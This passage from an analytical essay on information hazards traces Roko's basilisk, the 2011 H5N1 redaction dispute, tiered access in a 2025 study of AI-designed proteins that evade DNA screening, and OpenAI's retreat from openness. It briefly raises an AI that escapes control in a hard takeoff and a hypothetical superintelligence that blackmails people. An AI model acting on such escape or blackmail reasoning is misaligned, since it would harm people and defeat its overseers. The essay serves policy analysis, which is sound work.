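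A government outside the agreement could also use a list of banned topics as a guide, just as it could use Navaie's public log. Keeping the list secret would avoid this, but then researchers could not know what they were forbidden to do.

### How far the comparison holds

In the spring of 1939 only two groups in the world were measuring the neutrons released by fission, and one editor saw nearly every important American physics paper. The agreement still failed because of one laboratory. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. That is a small profession, but far too large to reach an agreement by telegram, as the physicists tried to do. Some computer scientists also share their code publicly as they work. Joliot's demand that a pact cover every laboratory likely to take up the question is even harder to meet now, and Scher's paper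 is largely about how to meet it.

The physical obstacles to a bomb were much greater than the intellectual ones. Ord attributes about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget to separating the two main isotopes of uranium, a job so large that many scientists at first thought it impossible in practice. A country that knew all the physics still needed the factories. The partial equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which only a handful of companies make, and this is why the 2025 draft agreement combines limits on research with controls on chips. But a better algorithm lets people do more with the chips they have, while no published paper could have removed the Manhattan Project's need for uranium. Controlling chips alone would therefore not be enough, which is the best argument for restricting research as well. It also means that restrictions on AI research would have to contribute more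 to prevention than nuclear secrecy ever did.

Once physicists knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week, so hiding that idea would have achieved almost nothing. The need for fast neutrons was less obvious, and the American programme overlooked it for two years, until the British pointed it out. AI research probably has both obvious and less obvious ideas, and a censor would have to tell them apart in advance. Barnett's figures suggest that many AI ideas are easy to rediscover. Rediscovery may become easier still, because Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. A rival without access to a withheld paper could then set thousands of copies of a model to look for the result.

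## Roko's basilisk and the dispute over the word

In July 2010 the founder of an internet forum deleted a post because he feared that some version of its argument might harm the people who read it. People now call the argument Roko's basilisk, after the user who posted it and the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The feared harm was different from the danger of fission research in 1939, which did no harm to the physicists who read about it but might help somebody else build a weapon. Hardly anyone thinks Roko's argument works, but the deletion made it famous.

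### The post and the ban

Roko posted on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of MIRI, had set up in 2009. The post combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas that users often discussed there.

The first was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a very powerful AI should pursue what people want while leaving room for moral progress. The second was timeless decision theory, a rule for making a choice that is linked to someone else's, though neither causes the other. Suppose two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both betray, but a lone betrayer gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Betraying earns you more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both choose the same way, so you get $10 by cooperating and only $1 by betraying.

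Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, the fullest account of the episode, describes how Roko applied this idea. A benevolent superintelligence would want people to build it as soon as possible. It could not act on the past, but people in 2010 could try to predict it, and their prediction would be linked to its decision much as one copy's choice is linked to the other's. If they predicted that it would punish anyone who had known of the risks to humanity and had not given all their disposable income to reduce them, they might give more, so the AI would have a reason to be the kind that punishes. It would mainly target people who had thought about this argument, since they were best placed to predict it, so reading the post would put the reader in danger.

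Roko took this as a reason never to build such an AI. Some later accounts wrongly described the post as an argument for donating money.

Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He deleted the post and the discussion under it, saying that the post could give people nightmares and that thinking about a distant blackmailer in enough detail might give the blackmailer a motive. He also banned the topic from the site for about five years.

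Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never believed a benevolent AI would torture anyone. He was shocked that Roko, who did believe the idea might lead future AIs to torture people who had the thought, had posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky thought this version did not work but feared that some variant might. Because he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about any of them, he considered the likelihood of the danger irrelevant. He also called his outburst foolish.

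The ban prevented LessWrong users from explaining on their own site why they rejected the argument, or reassuring anyone it had frightened. Because of these harms, a tiny risk was not automatically enough to justify silence. Yudkowsky was also ruling on a post that attacked his own proposals, though there is no sign that this was his motive.

The ban also failed to contain the idea. An anonymous editor of the website RationalWiki inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that people on LessWrong accepted Roko's argument, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for years. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* published an article about it called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, one user wrote that probably a hundred more people had heard of the basilisk because of Yudkowsky's reaction.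 Another thought that Yudkowsky could hardly complain about people learning of it from RationalWiki after he had censored it on LessWrong.

Bostrom's warning that suppression can backfire applies here, and governments have made the same mistake. Liu and Writer's *Can knowledge hurt you?* describes the Smyth report, a general account of the atomic bomb that the Manhattan Project's scientists published in 1945. The second public edition omitted a few sentences from the first about fission products that interfere with a reactor. Soviet researchers noticed the omission and concluded that the effect mattered. We can't tell from such cases how often suppression fails, because nobody hears about the attempts that work, as one LessWrong user pointed out.

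### Why the argument fails

Most commenters on Roko's post rejected it, arguing that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone. By then people have already decided whether to give money, and torturing them only uses up resources.

Timeless decision theory complicates this objection, since Yudkowsky designed it for cases in which one agent's choice matters to another without causing anything, so he added other objections. Two agents can cooperate in this way only if each knows a great deal about how the other decides, and he thought that nobody on Earth knew enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it, even if they tried. The AI would also do best if people believed its threat but it never carried the threat out, and a person who cannot inspect the AI has no good reason to expect it to follow through. Someone who ignores all blackmail as a policy also gives a blackmailer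 no reason to start. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has formally shown which theories of this kind, if any, give in to blackmail. Yudkowsky said he was withholding further objections in case somebody used them to repair the argument.

If the argument fails, the basilisk hardly counts as an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*, a post about this confusion, suggests the phrase "infohazardous if true" for an idea that is either false or dangerous. Spreading such an idea does little good either way, so people who think it is false may still keep quiet about it. Onlookers then conclude that the danger is real, or that the people keeping quiet are fools for believing in it, and both happened with the basilisk. The same happens with untested ideas for building powerful AI, most of which turn out not to work.

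A false idea can also do harm. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered terrible nightmares about a punishing AI, a harm that did not depend on the reasoning being sound. A commenter on the "infohazardous if true" proposal mentions the Northwest Passage, which drew many European expeditions although the route they sought did not exist. Similarly, a mistaken idea for a more capable AI might inspire others to try something similar that works.

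### Two kinds of harm and a new word

If the basilisk had worked, it would have harmed the person who read about it, which most dangerous knowledge does not do. Liu and Writer give the example of a simpler method for making fentanyl that someone published anonymously online in the 1990s. Reading the recipe hurt nobody, but illegal laboratories used it to make much more of the drug, which contributed to a wave of fatal overdoses.

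Bostrom's term covers both kinds. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, used "self-infohazard" when she meant only harm to the person who knows the information. In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed using "infohazard" only for such cases, where a person would say, "Don't tell me that". His standard example is a spoiler, which a reader might pay a penny not to hear.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. The average person might well gain from knowing the method, since they could sell it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. He worried that "infohazard" had acquired a mystical air from its use for thoughts that hurt the thinker, and that people were now applying it to ordinary dangers. He wanted a separate word for those. He liked a commenter's pun, "outfohazard", but kept changing it to "exfohazard" in his head, and settled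 on that.

Several users objected that Bostrom's paper had already fixed the meaning of "infohazard" and that specialists in biodefence used it in his sense. One user thought harm to others was the more important idea and came up more often, so the familiar word should keep that meaning. He suggested calling the other kind of hazard a "cognitohazard", a term also used in the SCP Foundation, a collection of horror fiction written by its readers.

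Supporters of a change replied that most listeners take a "hazard" to be something that could hurt them. One user imagined rich people who call money a "finance-hazard" because they want to keep everyone else poor. Another described a church whose leaders call a priest's past abuse of children an infohazard because the news would distress the congregation. The leaders would be using the word correctly by Bostrom's definition, but their listeners might wrongly assume that everyone has a reason to keep quiet.

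Yudkowsky's narrow sense of "infohazard" did not replace Bostrom's. About six months later, one user still mostly heard the word in its original sense, and LessWrong's glossary still gives Bostrom's definition. Some people who write about AI adopted "exfohazard", but they define it differently. Liu and Writer apply it to knowledge that would make a rogue AI easier to build, but also to military plans and corporate trade secrets, which would include the paint manufacturer's drying process. In *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, a discussion of whether to publish work on AI safety, one commenter defines it as a quicker way to say "information that should not be leaked". Under that definition, calling something an exfohazard already means that it should not be published, so it makes no sense to then ask whether to publish it.

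### Can a rational agent lose by learning?

Taylor, writing before Yudkowsky's proposal, doubted that self-infohazards were common. She started from an old result in decision theory that an ideally rational agent, judging by its own beliefs and goals, cannot expect to lose by learning a fact.

Let $w$ be a possible state of the world, $P(w)$ the probability that the agent gives it, and $u(w,a)$ the value to the agent of taking act $a$ in that state. Before acting, the agent may make an observation with possible results $o$. Then

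$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid o)\,u(w,a)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_w P(w)\,u(w,a).$$

The right side is the expected value of the best single act when the agent chooses without the observation. On the left, the agent sees the result before choosing the best act, and the outer sum averages over the possible results. The left side can never be smaller, because the agent could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, which would make the two sides equal. The agent changes its act only when the result makes another one look better.

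A farmer thinks a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. A hardy crop will earn her 4 either way, while a delicate crop will earn 10 if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry. Without further information, she should plant the delicate crop, which has an expected value of 5. If she can learn the weather in advance, she will plant the delicate crop for a wet summer and earn 10, or the hardy one for a dry summer and earn 4. Her expected earnings are then 7, so the information is worth 2 to her.

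The result concerns expectations, so a fact may still hurt her in a particular year. Suppose she has only a forecast that is right nine times in ten, whether the summer is wet or dry. If it predicts a dry summer, she plants the hardy crop, and if the summer is then wet, she earns 4 instead of 10. It was true that the forecast said "dry", but that fact misled her. She still gains on average from listening, since her expected earnings with the forecast are 6.5.

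The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Familiar self-infohazards violate the main ones.

Good assumes that the agent doesn't mind having the information, but someone waiting to watch a football match does mind learning the score. He also assumes that learning the fact does not affect the events on which success depends. Roko's argument would violate this assumption if it worked, because the AI would punish people partly for having thought about it. Ordinary blackmail violates it too, since, as Bostrom points out under the heading of commitment hazards, nobody can blackmail a person who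 doesn't know that the blackmailer has compromising information about her. Finally, Good assumes that the agent always does what it expects to be best, but Bostrom's recovering alcoholic may not do so after reading a vivid description of a fine wine.

### When other people learn the fact

The theorem concerns one agent, and the result can reverse when somebody else learns the fact. Suppose that a rival loses whatever the farmer gains. Before she learns the weather, she expects to gain 5 and he expects to lose 5. Once she knows it, both figures rise to 7, so he would like to keep the forecast from her. Taylor's example is the computer game StarCraft, where Bob can prepare for Alice's attack if he learns which units she is building. Taylor finds it strange to call this an information hazard when Alice is benefiting from knowing something that Bob does not.

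People who want the same thing can also do worse by learning a fact, but Taylor found it hard to construct a convincing case. In one example, Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other. They know of only one nearby café, Carol's, so both would go there. But if Derek advertises his own café on a billboard, and it is about as good as Carol's, each may wonder which one the other will choose, and they may miss each other. Either of them could ignore the billboard, but that helps only if the other does too.

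Taylor points out that if Derek's café were much better, both would go there and be glad of the advertisement, and if it were much worse, both would stay with Carol's. The billboard does harm only when the cafés are close in quality, and Derek would have to know that they were. She even suggests that his silence could then reveal something, since he would have advertised a better café.

An example of information harming a whole group is easier to construct when people's interests differ. Suppose that each of 1,000 people would gain 1 by learning a secret, but that each person who knows it reduces everyone's payoff by 0.01, perhaps by adding to the chance of a disaster. Anyone who learns it gains a net 0.99, but if all of them learn it, each gains 1 and loses 10. They would all have been better off if nobody had known the secret, even though each was right to expect a gain from learning it.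 Yudkowsky's recipe for household nuclear weapons has this structure.

### Does the label mark a conflict?

Taylor concludes that use of the word "infohazard" is evidence of a conflict of interest. If information seldom harms people who share a goal, frequent talk of infohazards suggests that the people involved do not share one. She went through 33 of Bostrom's types and judged 12 to be unambiguously adversarial, meaning that one party gains at another's expense. Another 5 include adversarial situations, 2 are ambiguous, and 2 involve significant differences of interest. Most of the remaining 12 depend on people not behaving like ideal agents.

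Taylor admits that counting examples is not a particularly strong argument, since Bostrom may have picked them in a biased way. Her list also leaves out development hazards, which can arise without a rival and matter most for publishing AI research. And even when there is a conflict, it may not be between the person who keeps the secret and the person who asks for it. Taylor counts data hazards as adversarial because Bostrom discusses malicious users. But if a laboratory withholds the genome of a virus, the conflict is between a would-be murderer and everyone else, and most people who never see the genome are on the laboratory's side.

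Taylor is more persuasive about people who claim to withhold information for the listener's own good. A cult leader may tell his followers that they are not ready for certain truths. They cannot check this, because he is withholding the evidence they would need to judge him. He has also chosen to learn these things himself, and Taylor has rarely, if ever, heard of anyone in that position who regretted it. Roko later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", but he had published them, not withheld them. Even an apparently harmless case can hide a conflict of interest. Taylor knows of a large technology company that does not let its engineers read the European Union's privacy law and gives them guidelines from its lawyers instead. The guidelines are easier to follow, but the rule also lets the company say that it did not knowingly break the law.

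Yudkowsky replied that English already has the word "secret" for information that one person wants to keep from another because it would help the other person and harm the one keeping it. He wanted a technical term for the rarer cases where true knowledge harms the person who has it, or where a group's shared knowledge harms the group. Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition of information hazards includes secrets, and that people at MIRI used the term in the same way for dangerous technology.

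Yudkowsky and Taylor are each right about a different use of the word. Most information hazards are secrets, as Yudkowsky says, and calling them hazards can obscure whose interests the secrecy serves. But some information can still harm a whole group, and Taylor's argument gives no reason to doubt someone merely for warning of such a harm. Someone who gives such a warning can often say who might misuse the information and roughly how, without revealing it, so their reasons for silence are easier to examine than the cult leader's.

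Taylor recommends working out who loses when information stays hidden, and she warns that people who cannot work this out may be the ones who lose. The workers who breathed the paint manufacturer's vapour would have been in that position.

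## Biology: the bird flu papers of 2011 and the protein design study of 2025

Researchers with a dangerous result can take a middle course between publishing and hiding it by publishing the finding and giving the details only to people with a good reason to see them. The US government's advisers proposed this for two papers on bird flu in 2011, but nobody could make it work. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft did something similar with a study of how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, after an organisation had agreed to hold the details and decide who could have them.

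### The request to redact

The two flu papers concerned H5N1, a virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal, though some scientists objected that mild cases go uncounted. The virus did not spread readily from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each reported a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

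The US government had funded both studies and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what the journals should do. The government had set up this expert panel after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals leave out key details. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted to warn the world that H5N1 might cause a pandemic without telling anyone how to start one. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a secondary concern was that other laboratories would repeat the experiments and have accidents.

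In Bostrom's terms, the board treated the papers as a data hazard but did not try to keep the idea secret. Fouchier had already made the idea public by announcing his result at a conference, and the press covered the story widely. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

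The board had no legal power over publication, as Gerald Epstein of the research organisation RAND notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). Journals had refused such requests before. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* printed an analysis of a possible attack on the food supply after the US health department asked it not to. This time the journals and the authors agreed, according to Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). But *Science* agreed only on condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to all responsible scientists who asked for them.

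Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days to allow time for debate, but the pause lasted a year.

### The reversal

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in Geneva. Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data at the meeting and then revised their papers to clarify some points. The US government asked the board to review the papers again.

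The board met on 29 and 30 March, heard from the authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections, and warned him not to add anything that would make misuse easier.

The board said it supports unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or unless the risk is so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority decided that the revised papers fell below this threshold, which Bostrom's definition does not include. They also thought the results might help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and that other countries would resent the United States for withholding information they could use. The six dissenters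 thought Fouchier's paper would be directly useful to an attacker. They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because the world's surveillance systems were not equipped to catch such a virus before it spread, and they feared the results might distract the people doing the surveillance.

Kawaoka attributed the reversal to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Another reason, board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp, was that the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

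Sharing the details only with scientists who had a legitimate need for them would have been hard. Somebody would have had to keep the details safe, choose the recipients from around the world, and answer for mistakes. Many of the people with the best claim were health officials in countries where H5N1 was common among birds, so the group would have been large and mostly outside American control. One of the two papers came from the Netherlands, and Ron Atlas, a biologist who had helped write an influential report on such research, pointed out that the United States can classify only its own work. The board also mentioned unsolved legal questions and asked the government to build a mechanism for the next case.

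Without that mechanism, the board could only recommend publishing a paper in full or not at all. Some of the 12 members who voted for Fouchier's paper may have preferred redaction, so the vote doesn't show that all 12 thought its details were safe for anyone to read. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

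### Rules for experiments

The board complained that a finished manuscript is a poor stage at which to start considering misuse, since the authors, their colleagues and the reviewers have all read it by then. At the end of March 2012 the White House introduced a policy that required agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, both before funding it and while it was under way. If the scientists could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask them to redact their papers, or it could classify the work or withdraw the funding.

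According to Epstein, the health department began in 2013 to require special approval for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and one condition was that scientists share the results broadly. In 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the government paused funding for a wider class of flu and coronavirus experiments. Under the rules that replaced the pause in 2017, scientists had only to communicate the results "responsibly", because broad sharing might sometimes help people misuse them.

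The health department reviewed only four projects in seven years under its 2017 rules. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might fall under the rules. Epstein concludes that either the staff misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was escaping review. Some scientists objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that the alternative to predicting the results is to finish an experiment before learning whether it should have been done.

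In July 2026 the U.S. government went further with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which holds that some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". The policy, which was due to take effect in mid-November, ends federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning certain experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. Privately funded laboratories are exempt for now. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are broad and that stopping the work will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight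 of foreign collaboration*).

The ban stops experiments before there are any results to withhold, so it avoids the problem the board could not solve in 2012, but it also gives up whatever the experiments would have taught. The policy is less strict about AI. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a group of officials from several agencies will monitor biological research that uses AI, but the government will not cut off its funding. Wain-Hobson adds that purely computational work remains permissible unless it involves an "entity of concern". He found no definition of "concern" among the policy's abbreviations and no list of the countries meant.

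### The protein design study

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order could produce something dangerous, such as a toxin. In a computational study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI tools could design altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software missed. They then helped to improve the software.

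The team borrowed its procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw often keep it secret until a fix is ready. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, writes in *When AI Meets Biology* that the work began in late 2023 with preparations for a workshop. For ten months the researchers worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test the screening software and write patches for it. They waited until the patches were in wide use before telling the public, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

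Even with the patches in place, the methods and the record of failures might have helped an attacker. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could check the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper, which describes the weakness and the repair, and sorted the underlying data and code into tiers by how dangerous they seemed. Summaries that carry little risk are in the lowest tier, with sensitive technical data above them and the most important software above that.

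The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds this material. A researcher who wants it gives a name, an affiliation and a purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material and includes a promise not to pass it on. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over.

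The secrecy is supposed to end when the risk subsides, and IBBIS can then release the material. Horvitz gives no date and doesn't explain how anyone will decide that the risk has subsided. Breit's committee made authors a similar promise in 1940, but the end of a war is easier to recognise than the end of a technical risk. A permanent endowment also removes one of the usual pressures to end the secrecy, since nobody will need to justify the cost of another year.

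Horvitz contrasts the system with reliance on secrecy. The information is still secret from anyone the committee turns away, but people can apply for access through a set procedure. *Science* had asked the US government for such a procedure in 2011.

### The two arrangements compared

The possible harm was larger in 2011 because flu, unlike a toxin, spreads from person to person. The likelihood of harm was uncertain in both cases. Even with a classified briefing, the flu board could not agree whether Fouchier's paper would help an attacker. In the protein case, later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools might not yet be good enough to produce working proteins that also evade detection by the improved software.

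Secrecy was more useful in 2025 because the team could wait until companies had installed the patches, which made much of what an attacker might have learned out of date. Protecting the world's population against a new flu would have been much harder, and the board noted that both groups had used well-known techniques that other laboratories were likely to try. However, a skilled attacker may not need the data that Microsoft restricted by tiers, because many powerful tools are openly available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a study that rated 23 per cent of the best biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. Withholding the data therefore probably hinders mainly less skilled people.

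Redacting the flu papers would have kept information from health officials who might have needed it in an outbreak. The tiers mostly inconvenience scientists who want to check or extend a study. These scientists can apply for access, but a sceptic must ask permission and sign a non-disclosure agreement before looking for mistakes.

A US government panel tried to set the terms in 2011, and people in other countries had reason to ask why Americans should decide. In 2025 the researchers set the terms themselves, with the journal's consent, and let a committee outside Microsoft judge later requests for access. This is better than having Microsoft judge them, but the committee is not fully independent, because Microsoft pays for the system. The follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), lists authors from Microsoft, IBBIS,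 and firms that make DNA or screening software. It found that the patched tools held up well overall, though some did better than others, and it identifies their makers only by number. Naming the weakest tool could help an attacker choose a target, but withholding the name also spares its maker embarrassment and deprives DNA companies of information they would want when choosing a tool.

Horvitz believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard, and he hopes that other fields will copy the model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar approach to the AI tools themselves, with stricter checks on users for riskier tools. But this exception to openness could become routine. The follow-up study's data statement says only that the supplementary data "represent a potential information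 hazard" and that readers can request access through IBBIS. Navaie would have required the authors to explain how somebody might misuse the data and when a committee would review the restriction.

### The gap in public evidence

Tiered access can preserve the evidence behind a single paper, but much of the evidence about AI and biological weapons never reaches the public. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote their report with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, list information hazards and the law among the reasons these risks are hard to assess. A researcher who studies whether AI helps people make a weapon, or who publishes the results, might inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

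The most informative experiment is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Since researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, they often use a harmless task that resembles part of the work and then have to guess how far the result applies to the real task. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A more recent one found that AI systems without safeguards helped substantially. Some developers publish detailed results, others give few details, and some withhold results entirely because they are sensitive. Governments also classify much of what they know. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the available tests overstate or understate the risk.

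Secrecy is only partly to blame, since these studies are also expensive and raise ethical problems of their own. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. That may have been prudent, but an outsider who suspects that a company is exaggerating the danger, or playing it down, often cannot see the results that would settle the matter. The case for secrecy depends on the first of the five questions, how likely and how large the harm is, and secrecy makes that question harder to answer.

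### Reticence and caution

Some people who work on biosecurity within effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, complain that secrecy has spread well beyond dangerous details. Even senior specialists disagree about what counts as an information hazard. Newcomers cannot easily learn which topics to avoid, because explaining why a topic is dangerous may mean discussing it. So they say little and defer to their seniors, and the next group learns from them to say even less. The critics say junior people end up working on a short list of approved ideas, such as better protective equipment, without having heard the arguments for them. Officials grow suspicious of advocates who will not fully explain their fears.

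The critics suggest a written guide to what people may discuss, a trusted person whom newcomers can ask, and a private forum. A grantmaker in the field agreed that there was a problem but thought information hazards caused only part of it. The grantmaker's own organisation also held work back for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time and worries about donors and public relations, which seemed easier to fix. Outsiders who see only that work is being held back may wrongly assume that information hazards are the only reason.

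The case for caution begins with the fact that a secret can be released at any time but cannot be taken back. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps to start projects on long-term risks, collected this and other arguments in a survey of writing on information hazards. Another argument is that many criminals and terrorists are not masterminds and may pick up from others an idea they would never have had themselves, which counters the common claim that a determined attacker would find the information anyway. Experts who find an idea obvious are poor judges of how obvious it is to such people. Nonlinear's example is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been possible but became much more common after publicity about it.

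These are good reasons to wait when in doubt, particularly if a fix is coming, but weaker reasons to wait indefinitely. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if people die in an outbreak because someone withheld a result that would have led to a vaccine. These reasons also do not support vague rules, since a newcomer who does not know what is dangerous may keep quiet about a useful idea or reveal a harmful one.

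## OpenAI's turn from openness, 2016 to 2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit AI laboratory that promised to spread the technology as widely as possible. Three weeks later, two of its founders agreed by email that it should one day share less. In 2019 it withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in steps over nine months. OpenAI's founders had a reason for secrecy years before they had anything dangerous to keep secret, whereas the flu researchers had finished their experiments before anyone asked them to leave out details.

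### An essay and an email

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI to the entrepreneur Elon Musk. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' messages, Altman thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Yet when OpenAI launched the next month, he told the journalist Steven Levy that everything it developed would be available to everyone. Altman and Musk feared that one company or person might control a very powerful AI. Altman argued that if many people had AI, the good majority could contain the occasional bad actor.

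Scott Alexander argued against this plan six days after the launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test his for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander accepts that openness makes sense if AI advances slowly and is easy to control, because it keeps any one group from gaining too much power. But he thinks this benefit is too small to justify the risk of openness if AI advances quickly and is hard to control.

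On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay. He wrote that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Early releases of the email hid the sender's name, but *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints court documents, identifies him. Hassabis had a stake in the question, because DeepMind and OpenAI were competing for the same researchers and a promise of openness helped OpenAI to attract them.

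Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and one of its leading scientists, replied within the hour. He summarised the essay's worry without arguing against it and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, so it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

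The founders were willing to say some of this in public. In March 2016, a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer saying that doing so was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. His draft did not mention recruitment. When Musk sued the company, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source its most advanced AI. In the body of its statement, the quotation stops just before the words about recruitment.

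Those words show that openness had served OpenAI's own interest. A laboratory that plans to stop sharing its science when the science becomes dangerous will probably stop at about the time the science becomes valuable, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which was the reason. The argument about danger could still be correct.

### Does the argument hold?

Sutskever's version of the argument depends on a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from modest to superhuman ability. Alexander's example is an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, by 1 February. He reasons that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach nuclear weapons. The step from an animal's mind to a human one may therefore be small, and programmers who know the basic principles may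 only have to simulate more neurons.

AI has progressed more slowly than in his example, through a long series of steadily better models in the almost eleven years since the essay. This is evidence against a jump from cow to mathematician within a month. It is weaker evidence about what will happen once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Many people who expect a hard takeoff think it would come then.

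The argument also depends on a safe AI being harder to build than an unsafe one. This is true almost by definition if safety takes any extra work, so what matters is how much. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives the hypothetical examples of a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is finished, and one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. Either could make a developer lose the lead in a close race. But developers who want to sell an AI also want it to do what they intend, so some safety work improves the product and doesn't set them back in the race.

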